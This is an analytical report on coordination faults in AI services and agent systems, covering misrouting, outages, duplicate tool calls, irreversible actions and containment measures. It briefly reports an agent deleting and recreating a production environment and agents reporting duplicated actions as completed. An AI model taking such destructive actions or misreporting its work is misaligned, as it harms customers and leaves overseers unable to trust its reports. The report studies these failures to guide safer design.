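About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many users because each user sends so many. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a run with 100 model calls has a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", however, so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones.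 This concentrates the bad answers in fewer conversations, but those conversations get them repeatedly.

Anthropic released changes to small groups first and ran benchmarks, but neither caught the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two other bugs, which garbled the output of some servers, overlapped with the misrouting and made user reports contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change. Engineers running a staged rollout need a way to tell faulty machines from working ones, and Anthropic did not have a good way to do this for answer quality.

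Only the misrouting was a coordination fault. The other two bugs, a misconfiguration and a compiler error, were on the servers that run the models. None of the three stopped the service, and Anthropic's status page lists them under the title *Model output quality* (2025).

### Keywords, text matching and models as routers

A router can also fail because its rule for choosing is too crude. The first experiment in *OrchestraBench* compared several rules on 26 tasks. Its routers chose among four ways to handle a task (call a tool directly, run code, split the task up, or just reason) rather than among models or providers. This is similar to model selection because in both cases a program has to judge what kind of work a request needs.

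Each task came with a description and some labels, such as a complexity score. In 16 "aligned" cases the labels matched what the task required. In ten "adversarial" cases the labels were missing or misleading, but the description made the right choice clear.

| Router | All 26 cases | Aligned | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same choice | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| Rules based on keywords and labels | 62% | 100% | 0% |
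| Simple text matching on the description | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The keyword router got every aligned case right and every adversarial case wrong, which is worse than ignoring the task. The language model got every case right in three separate passes. But the text-matching router, which only compares the words of a description with sample text for each option, missed just two cases. Whether the router used the description mattered most, and using it does not require a language model.

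The test is small, and the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. They also designed the adversarial cases to defeat a router that relies on labels, so the keyword router's 0% on those cases does not show how often it would fail in real use. That depends on how common misleading labels are. If a fraction $m$ of tasks has them, the table implies that the keyword router is right on $1 - m$ of all tasks and the text matcher on about $0.875 + 0.125m$. The keyword router is therefore better when fewer than about 11% of tasks have misleading labels. This threshold is only a rough guide because it is based on 16 aligned cases.

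A language model may be the most accurate router, but using one adds a model call before every request. If the router's model comes from the same provider as the model it chooses, an outage at that provider stops both models.

### How often providers are down

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI reported on their status pages up to August 2024. The median gap between incidents on OpenAI's API was about two days, and the median incident took 1.2 hours to resolve. Anthropic's API had a similar median gap and a median resolution time of 0.8 hours.

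Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* compiled more recent figures from the companies' own status pages on 4 September 2026. They are compared below, converted to hours of downtime per 90 days.

| | Average up to August 2024 | 90 days to 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| OpenAI API | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude website | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| Anthropic API | 1.7 | 10.8 |

OpenAI's API seems to have become more reliable and Anthropic's much less so. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% uptime in the 90 days to 10 June 2026, or about 18 hours of downtime. The September figure was already an improvement on this.

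These numbers should be read with some caution. Chu and colleagues followed OpenAI in counting a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, which understates downtime for the affected users, and the 2026 figures may use a different weight. Some published figures are also hard to believe. OpenAI's page listed 100% uptime for Codex, its coding agent, over the 90 days to 4 September, although the company had reported incidents affecting Codex on 23 July and 3 September.

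Spikes in user complaints about Anthropic's Claude have also become more common. The analytics firm Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. A fast-growing service would show some increase on this measure even if it were no less reliable, because the median partly reflects days when it had fewer users.

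None of this shows how much of the downtime comes from coordination. Only about 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected came with a post-mortem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, names infrastructure as the main cause, but that category can include both the control plane and the data plane. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations, with no separate category for routing.

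### One provider, many agent products

When a provider fails, several of its products often go down together. In Chu and colleagues' data, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services they tracked. OpenAI isolated its services better, and 58% of its incidents affected only one.

On 13 November 2026, an outage at Anthropic disrupted its API, Claude Code, the connectors that link Claude to outside tools, and Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. According to Anthropic (2026), errors on the main services had returned to normal levels about two and a half hours after engineers started investigating, but scheduled tasks were still running more than two hours late and some never ran. A person who gets an error can try again, but nobody may be watching a scheduled agent, so a skipped run can go unnoticed until someone misses the result.

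Switching to a different model from the same company would not have helped these users, because the connectors and the scheduler were affected too. It would have helped on 10 November, when overload errors hit only two of Anthropic's models for four minutes and customers could have switched to another. But on 23 November, errors affected all of Anthropic's main models at once (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). That incident lasted 78 minutes.

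Model providers also depend on outside infrastructure companies. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Codex got errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) attributes the errors to a maintenance failure at an unnamed infrastructure company, and the date and details match the Azure outage in the West US region. After service first recovered, the infrastructure company's automatic defence against traffic floods switched on in other regions and dropped legitimate traffic, causing a second wave of errors. A customer whose backup model ran in the same cloud could have lost both models.

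### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Customers usually protect themselves by signing up with more than one provider, which works if the providers fail at different times. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that one could back up another, but their data are a little less clear. The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs had outages on the same day only once, about as often as chance would produce. But ChatGPT had outages on seven of the 29 days when Claude's website did, while chance would produce about three, given that ChatGPT had outages on 11% of days. Both companies have more incidents on weekdays and during working hours, which may explain the extra overlap without any shared cause.

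On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI, all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, lined up the incident records and found an overlap of 93 minutes. The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026):

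- OpenAI reported a routing error that lasted from 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, followed later by another period of errors.
- Anthropic reported an unspecified infrastructure issue.
- SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

An overlap of over an hour between outages at three services is weaker evidence of a common cause than their uptime figures suggest. If each service were down 0.5% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year. But outages cluster in working hours, and status pages log many small incidents that barely affect the uptime figure. Notebookcheck counted 36 OpenAI incidents in July. If each stayed open for two hours, OpenAI would have had one open about a tenth of the time, and overlaps between logged incidents would be fairly common.

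The Memphis centre is the obvious candidate for a shared cause because SpaceXAI rents computing power to others, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has blamed it. Early suspicion fell on the big cloud providers, though AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, and Cloudflare reported no significant disruption. The three outages may have been unrelated.

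### Backup providers behind one gateway

Customers who use several providers often send every request through a gateway, a program that passes it to one provider and switches to another if the first fails. The gateway is a coordinator in front of redundant copies, so the formula $U \approx s + c^n$ applies. Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time, about as much as Anthropic's API was in September, and the gateway is down 0.01%.

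| Arrangement | Downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One provider, no gateway | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers, perfect gateway | 13 minutes |
| Two independent providers, gateway down 0.01% | 66 minutes |
| The same, with 5% of each provider's downtime shared | 3.3 hours |
| The same, and the switch fails one time in five | 11.5 hours |

A backup provider is well worth having, even behind an imperfect gateway. The gateway causes 80% of the downtime in the third row, which is the pattern that redundancy produces in clouds, but it matters much less in the last two rows. The fourth row uses the beta-factor model, in which the shared part represents things like a common cloud region. In the last row, most of the downtime occurs when the backup is running but the customer cannot use it.

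The one-in-five failure rate is made up, but failed switches are probably common. Ticong warns that the backup may lack the right credentials or permissions, expect requests in a different format, or start without the context the agent had built up. A tool tied to one vendor may have no way to switch until engineers change it. Ticong recommends removing the main model from a workflow before an outage happens, to see whether people can finish the same task with the backup.

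A bad routing rule in a gateway can also affect every request at once, like the bad configuration files at Google and Cloudflare. If the gateway switches to a weaker model without recording the change, the failure is silent, much like GPT-5's on its launch day. Requests still succeed, so the gateway looks healthy while agents that depend on the stronger model make worse decisions.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

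A second provider can also be useful while both are running, because one model can check the other's work. This works only if the two models make different mistakes.

Models from different makers make the same mistakes more often than their separate origins might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same maker or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which corrected for the agreement expected by chance, also found that mistakes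 became more similar as models became more capable. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the overlap today could be larger or smaller.

Suppose a harness asks two models the same question and accepts the answer if they agree. If both are wrong on 6% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the harness accepts a wrong answer to 3.6% of all questions. If they gave the same wrong answer in only a third of those cases, the figure would be 2%. Adding a third model would help less than the number of models suggests because it would tend to make the same mistakes, just as a tenth identical server adds little when all the servers share a fault.

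During an outage, it is much less of a problem if the backup model makes mistakes similar to those of the model it replaces. The customer mainly wants the agent to carry on as before, and a model that behaves similarly is more likely to work with the same prompts and tools.

Models still differ enough to be worth combining. *OrchestraBench* cites an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which at least one of several agents was right 95.5% of the time. The system that combined their answers was right 87.4% of the time, so on about 8% of the questions it returned a wrong answer even though some agent had the correct one.

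## Tool dispatch and actions that cannot be undone

When a model gives a bad answer, the user can usually ask again, but a tool call can change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance or a production database, and repeating the call may make things worse. The tool dispatcher makes these calls, so its faults can cause harm that downtime figures don't measure.

### One call, from request to retry

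Suppose a company asks an agent to charge a customer 500 dollars for an invoice.

1. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the customer and the amount.
2. The harness compares the request with the tool's schema, a description of the fields the tool accepts.
3. The dispatcher checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool.
4. It adds the credentials that the payment company requires.
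5. The payment company receives the request and charges the card.
6. The reply goes back to the harness, which adds it to the model's context.
7. If the reply is an error or never arrives, the harness or the model may send the request again.

A fault in the first four steps usually stops the call before anything happens, and the agent gets an error. But the checks are narrow. A request for 5,000 dollars has the right form, and it passes the permission check if the agent may charge cards at all. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake can be undone. After step 5 the card has been charged, even if the agent never finds out.

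### When no reply comes back

If an agent's call to charge a customer's card times out, the request may have been lost, it may still be in progress, or the payment company may have charged the card but its reply was lost. The agent can't tell these cases apart, and a retry is right only if the request was lost. In the other two cases, it charges the customer twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated payment, email, ticketing and deployment services. Most runs included a deliberate fault, and a hidden record of completed actions showed whether the agent had done anything twice.

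When a reply was lost, the six strongest models looked up whether the action had gone through before retrying, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, the same lookup found nothing, so the agents often retried, duplicating the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs because the agents received no error indicating a problem.

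Li proves that checking cannot solve the problem of slow requests unless the agent knows how slow they can be. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when a request is lost, so it must resend the request within that time. If the original is only slow and takes an hour, the agent gets the same information during the first ten minutes, so it resends in that case too and causes a duplicate.

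Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes instead of three.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. A service that receives the same key twice performs the action once and returns the original result. When Li made the services accept a key for every such action, agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

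These rates depend on the faults Li chose, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. Agents never duplicated an action in runs without a fault. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an operator who relied on the agents' reports would have missed most of the duplicates.

### Retries that look like new requests

An idempotency key protects against duplicates only if the retry carries the same key. Ordinary software can store a request and resend it unchanged, but a model may write the request again with small differences.

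*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the idempotency key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period. If the harness recomputes the key for a retry after the model has changed "October services" to "Services for October", the key changes and the payment company charges the card again. The same happens if the retry falls into the next time period. The harness can avoid both problems by computing the key once and storing it with the task. In Li's tests with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, while 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did.

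Small wording changes can also affect whether a model reuses a key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. An edit to a tool's description could therefore change how a fleet of agents retries, much as a new data file can trigger a fault in unchanged code.

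Restoring an agent to an earlier state creates a similar risk. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a harness can always roll back the agent's own context by truncating it, but can only partly roll back the outside world. After a restore, the agent may have no record of a payment it has already made.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. After a restore, the agent generated a new reference number, so the bank accepted the transfer again. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. An ordinary program that picked a new random number after a restore would make the same mistake, but programmers can have it save the number before using it. This fix is harder to apply when a model also rewrites the rest of the request.

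Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems, including duplicate emails and repeated charges, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

### Restarts by the platform underneath

The cloud's own control plane can trigger these repeats. Agents often run in containers, packaged programs that platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes treat as disposable and routinely stop and replace. However, LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, is designed for conversations and unfinished runs to survive.

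Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph. Of the 265 that needed to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it when the process restarted and 41.5% when the platform replaced the container. Shutdowns can also interrupt running work, because LangGraph's production server gives unfinished runs up to 180 seconds to end, but Docker by default kills a container ten seconds after telling it to stop. All eight systems that the researchers could assess on this point kept the ten-second default.

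They then ran 12 of the systems and caused restarts, replacements and crashes. Of 16 failures predicted from the code, 14 occurred. On two systems, the server automatically resumed interrupted runs 10 to 221 seconds later and repeated the interrupted step. If that step had already sent an email, it could send another. A third system could not resume, so resubmitting the request repeated the run from the beginning.

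A cluster upgrade that is harmless for web servers could therefore make many agents repeat their last action within minutes of each other, even with the platform and the framework both working correctly. The sample covers public projects that use one framework, and commercial services may handle restarts better. Some developers have found the problem themselves. In project histories, Mastouri and colleagues found five repairs that guarded outside actions with an idempotency key or a similar marker.

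### Which actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi set out three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. Restoring one can also do new damage, such as by erasing edits a colleague made after the agent's mistake.

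They sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. About 62% only read information, and 21.5% were in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders even if the sender can delete the message later. The labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and moved 67 tools to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one.

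The 21.5% is a share of tools, and agents use some tools far more than others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at calls. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where agents presumably mostly read and edit files. Anthropic's own model made these judgements and could not distinguish real actions from tests. The irreversible share may also have changed since early 2026 as agents took on other kinds of work.

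Tools for reversing agents' actions are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism, and even fewer that could undo effects on outside systems.

### Faults inserted on purpose

The second experiment in *OrchestraBench* tested whether an agent recovers when something goes wrong partway through a task. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations and inserted one of five faults. It then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan approval, in which an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager each handle a stage. The table shows the share of 30 runs that still reached the right result.

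| Inserted fault | Arithmetic chain | Loan workflow |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A stage acts too early | 0% | 0% |

In the arithmetic chain, the agent recovered from a failed tool by doing the sum itself. It could not charge a card that way, so the 100% result is weak evidence about tools that act on outside systems.

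The last three faults left wrong information for later stages to use, and retrying did not help because that information was still there. A stronger and a weaker Claude model got almost the same results on the arithmetic chain. The stronger one, Opus 4.8, recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs.

In a further test, the agent had the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults and from ambiguous instructions. With the same permission but without the correct value, it recovered from 8%. The agent lacked a trustworthy value to compare its work against.

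Errors also reached more stages in longer pipelines. A single fault near the start corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages out of a possible one in a three-stage pipeline, and 4.7 out of a possible five in a seven-stage one. Each stage used the previous result, so this growth was partly built into the test. A real workflow may have stages that don't depend on each other. *OrchestraBench* used the same agent for every stage and inserted the faults through its prompts, so it is weak evidence about teams of separate agents.

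### Errors that nobody noticed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in which part of a personal-assistant system failed while every automated check still reported success. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs and used eight model providers. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu did not count faults that the tests had caught.

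In one incident, a damaged character caused requests to a model to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages in place of the summaries of the user's notes. A model then looked for themes in these messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. The fix was to send log messages to a separate channel. A better model might have recognised the error messages, but it would still have had no notes to analyse.

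Another incident began with a tool call that passed every check. The agent finished a task and saved a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The runtime reserved that filename, and any text in the file put the model in a mode where it replied with a fixed code. The gateway removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours.

Most of the incidents did not involve a model making things up. The largest group, eight incidents, consisted of skipped operating steps and misleading diagnostic tools. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked a backup. It had also blocked some of the diagnostic commands, and the system recorded their empty output as normal.

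Wu ran the system and classified its incidents with help from Claude, so no independent person checked the categories. The system also had only one user. A company with thousands would probably hear complaints sooner, although users of scheduled agents may not be watching.

### Agents as operators of infrastructure

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in an interruption at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Reuters summary of 20 February 2026.

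Amazon disputed this the same day in a public rebuttal that GeekWire called unusual. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. It now requires peer review for access to production systems. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false".

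The two accounts of the Cost Explorer incident may both be right, since Amazon describes why the agent could delete something and the newspaper describes the agent's decision to do so. Either narrower permissions or a better decision would have prevented the interruption. According to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), Amazon said that Kiro had broader permissions than the engineers expected. If so, the permission check in step 3 worked as designed and allowed the deletion.

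Creating and deleting resources are control-plane actions, so an agent with that access can make the same mistakes as a human operator, but faster, leaving people less time to object. The Cost Explorer incident affected one service in one region, so it doesn't show that agents make larger mistakes. It also can't show that agents make mistakes more often without a count of the changes that agents and people complete safely.

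Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute with the Financial Times in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of several recent outages had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that outage was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". By that account, the weakness was in whatever should have limited the error's effects.

### A dispatcher that stops and one that misdirects

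If 1,000 agents share a dispatcher and it stops for 30 minutes, the company loses 500 agent-hours. In this fail-stop failure, some tasks are late and others are half finished, but the agents do no further damage while they wait.

Now suppose a bad configuration file makes the dispatcher send the agents' calls to the live system instead of a test copy. The calls succeed, so the agents carry on. If each makes two changes a minute, 30 minutes produce 1,000 × 2 × 30 = 60,000 changes. If 1% are irreversible, that is 600 changes nobody can take back, and the company's monitoring would show no downtime. In general, the number of irreversible changes is

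$$H = N \cdot r \cdot t \cdot p,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents affected, $r$ the changes each makes per minute, $t$ the minutes until someone stops them and $p$ the irreversible share.

| Factor | Example | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 1,000 | Many customers on one hosted dispatcher | Separate dispatchers, staged rollouts |
| $r$ | 2 | Parallel subagents, automatic retries | Rate limits, human approval |
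| $t$ | 30 | Replies that look successful, runs nobody watches | Independent checks on results, a working off switch |
| $p$ | 1% | Payments, messages, deletions without backups | Drafts, delayed sending, saved earlier versions |

The least certain factor is probably $t$. If the fault lasted 13 hours, the shortest silence in Wu's study, the same agents would make 1.56 million changes, 15,600 of them irreversible. The 1% could also be too low, because Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, including those that only read. If one call in four changes something, 3.2% of changes are irreversible, which raises the 600 to 1,920. The total could also be lower, because many misdirected calls would fail when the live system had no matching record, and a fault that affected only a tenth of the calls would cut the total by 90%.

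An accident of this kind happened at the stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, without any AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight installed new code on its order router in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function, and on the missed server the flag switched that function on again. The function no longer counted the shares already traded, so it kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this record. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars.

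Only one server was faulty, but it made about 89,000 trades a minute. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts.

A shared fault like this can be the largest single accident without causing most of the harm. Suppose the 1,000 agents run all year and each gets one change in 1,000 wrong, independently of the others. They make about 10.5 million irreversible changes a year, so roughly 10,500 are wrong, compared with 600 from one half-hour dispatcher fault. The dispatcher would cause half of the harm only if the agents' own error rate fell to about one in 17,500.

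The harm also depends on what the changes are. Knight lost about 115 dollars per trade, and at that rate 600 changes would cost 69,000 dollars. For 600 changes to match Knight's total loss, each would have to cost about 770,000 dollars, which is plausible for deleting a company's only copy of its customer records but not for sending an unwanted email. If each change affected one machine, about 142,000 agents would have to work for half an hour to affect as many machines as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed.

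For the harm to be catastrophic, several things would have to be true at once:

- The agents have permission to take actions that are severe as well as irreversible.
- The fault pushes many of them towards the same harmful action, instead of scattering errors that mostly fail.
- The outside systems accept the changes as fast as the agents make them.
- Nobody notices, or nobody can stop the agents, until much of the damage is done.
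- The people affected cannot recover separately, for instance because the agents also damaged the systems they need for the repair.

The last condition could make the count of changes misleading. If an agent that operates infrastructure deleted one shared resource, such as a naming system or the only set of backups, the deletion would count as one irreversible change in the estimate, but it could do more damage than thousands of wrong payments.

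## Containment measures and how they carry over to agents

Operators of large services use several standard measures to contain coordination faults. Each mostly limits how many users a fault reaches, how long it lasts, or how fast the damage builds up. Agent systems can copy all of these measures, but several rely on an obvious sign that something has gone wrong, and agent failures often have no such sign.

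### Working from the last known state

Static stability requires a local copy of whatever the control plane last published, and enough spare capacity to run without it. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that the physical server hosting each EC2 virtual machine holds all the routing information it needs, so traffic continues when the control plane fails. Spare capacity is necessary because launching replacement machines depends on the control plane. For services spread over three zones, AWS therefore runs 50% more capacity than it needs, so that any two zones can carry the full load. In general, surviving the loss of one of $z$ zones takes $1/(z-1)$ extra capacity, or 100% with two zones and 33% with four. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* acknowledges that launching machines only when a zone fails is cheaper.

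During the October 2025 AWS outage, virtual machines that were already running kept working, but Redshift clusters that needed replacement machines stayed down, some until the next day. In December 2024, OpenAI's services lacked static stability, the ability to keep working when the control plane fails, because they needed the control plane to find each other.

In an agent system, each worker could keep its approved brief and, if the orchestrator stopped responding, finish its subtask or pause at a safe point. A worker needs the model for every step, and no stored answer can replace a model call, so it has to pause if the model provider is down too. Pausing requires saved progress, and in Mastouri and colleagues' study, 37% of the systems that needed to keep information would lose it in a restart.

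An old plan can also be unsafe to follow. A network route that was correct an hour ago is usually still correct, but a plan to pay a supplier may be wrong if the supplier has since sent a corrected invoice. Clouds have a milder version of this problem. AWS notes that a server cut off from EC2's control plane may miss a new firewall rule, so it could let in traffic that a customer has just tried to block. Similarly, a worker cut off from its orchestrator could miss an order to stop.

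A time limit is a reasonable compromise. Suppose each worker may keep acting for $L$ minutes after its last contact with the orchestrator. The workers can keep working through any orchestrator outage shorter than $L$, but they may also act for up to $L$ minutes after someone tries to stop them. In the example of 1,000 agents that together make 20 irreversible changes a minute, a 30-minute limit allows up to 600 changes, and a two-minute limit allows up to 40. Workers could have a long limit for reading and a short one for payments and deletions. They should also renew their limits at random times, because EC2's lease manager collapsed when a huge number of servers tried to renew at once.

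Static stability doesn't help if the orchestrator is running but wrong. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* notes that designers build control planes to fail rather than to provide incorrect information. The data plane uses its old state only when new state stops arriving. An orchestrator that runs on a language model will almost always produce some plan, so its workers would rarely go back to the old one. Ordinary code could check each new plan before it replaces the old one, for example that it still covers all ten countries and uses no new tools. This would only catch crude errors.

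### Releasing prompts in stages

After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone to release configuration the way it already released code. According to Cloudflare, Snapstone packages a change, sends it out gradually while monitoring the network's health, and reverses it automatically if there is a problem. Teams could do this before, but it took so much work that many did not. A package can now contain anything from a data file to a single control flag.

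Cloudflare also runs separate copies of the system that executes customers' programs, each for a different group of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first. It released changes to this system more than 50 times in one week, often with several releases rolling out at once. The drawbacks are that several versions run side by side and free customers get most of the faulty ones.

A rollout stage catches a fault only if something in that stage triggers it. Google wrote that with a feature flag, it would have caught its June 2025 fault in staging. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) asks how Google could know this, since the fault took two weeks to appear in production.

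An agent operator can send a new prompt, tool description or routing rule to 1% of runs first. The difficulty is knowing whether those runs are healthy. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers outright, so a handful of test machines would probably have been enough. A worse prompt may only raise the share of runs that fail, say from $p_0$ to $p_1$. If the operator knows $p_0$ well from the other 99% of runs, the number of runs on the new prompt needed for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

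$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

The table assumes that 10% of runs fail on the old prompt and that 200 runs a day use the new one.

| Failures on the new prompt | Runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | Under 3 hours |
| 15% | 315 | 1.6 days |
| 12% | 1,850 | 9 days |
| 11% | 7,240 | 36 days |

These times assume that someone grades every run correctly. Without such grading, the detection time $D$ in the formula $b = \min(1, D/S)$ can be days or weeks for an agent, so an hour-long rollout gives almost no protection. Benchmarks and small trial groups failed to catch Anthropic's misrouting bug, which went unfixed for 30 days.

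The first 1% of runs can also do permanent harm, since a bad prompt may send real payments, whereas a bad web release shows some users an error page. Agents should therefore work on drafts or test copies in the early stages of a release. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm.

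A staged rollout can also mix versions within one task, with an orchestrator that has new tool definitions briefing workers that have the old ones. Keeping each run on its starting version avoids this, but a run that lasts for days then keeps any defect in that version until someone stops it.

### Checkers that share a model

Few operators can pay people to grade thousands of runs, so the grader is usually another model, which may have the same blind spots as the agents it grades. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose voting as a remedy in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They split a task into small steps, run each step several times on different models, and take the most common answer. They calculate that if each model is wrong 5% of the time, five voters have an error rate of 0.11%. With up to 13 voters they reach 3.4 errors per million steps, and they report achieving that rate in three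 business applications. Cheaper models cut the cost by 80%, but voting made runs 47% slower.

The calculation assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. Patel and colleagues justify this partly by running each copy with a different random seed, and they also analyse what happens if errors are correlated. The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each model errs on 5% of steps and 5% of those errors are common to all the models, then they all give the same wrong answer on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of steps. That is 2,500 errors per million steps, about 700 times the reported rate, and adding voters does not reduce these shared errors. Even 5% may be too low, since in one study pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

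Voting also needs steps with a single correct answer that someone can verify, a condition Patel and colleagues include in their definition of a step. Most plans have no such answer, so voting is least suited to the orchestrator's planning, where a mistake can spoil a whole run.

Reid and colleagues call the danger of building agents on similar models "monoculture collapse". They separately describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Showing the checker the evidence without the worker's conclusion may reduce conformity bias, but it won't correct a misconception that both models share. Where possible, it is better to check the agent's report against an outside source, such as the bank's records for a payment.

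### Dividing a service into cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles a fixed share of the customers and depends on no other cell. A simple router sends each request to the right cell based on an identifier such as the customer's number. If there are ten cells and a bad release or a corrupt request brings down one, 90% of requests are unaffected.

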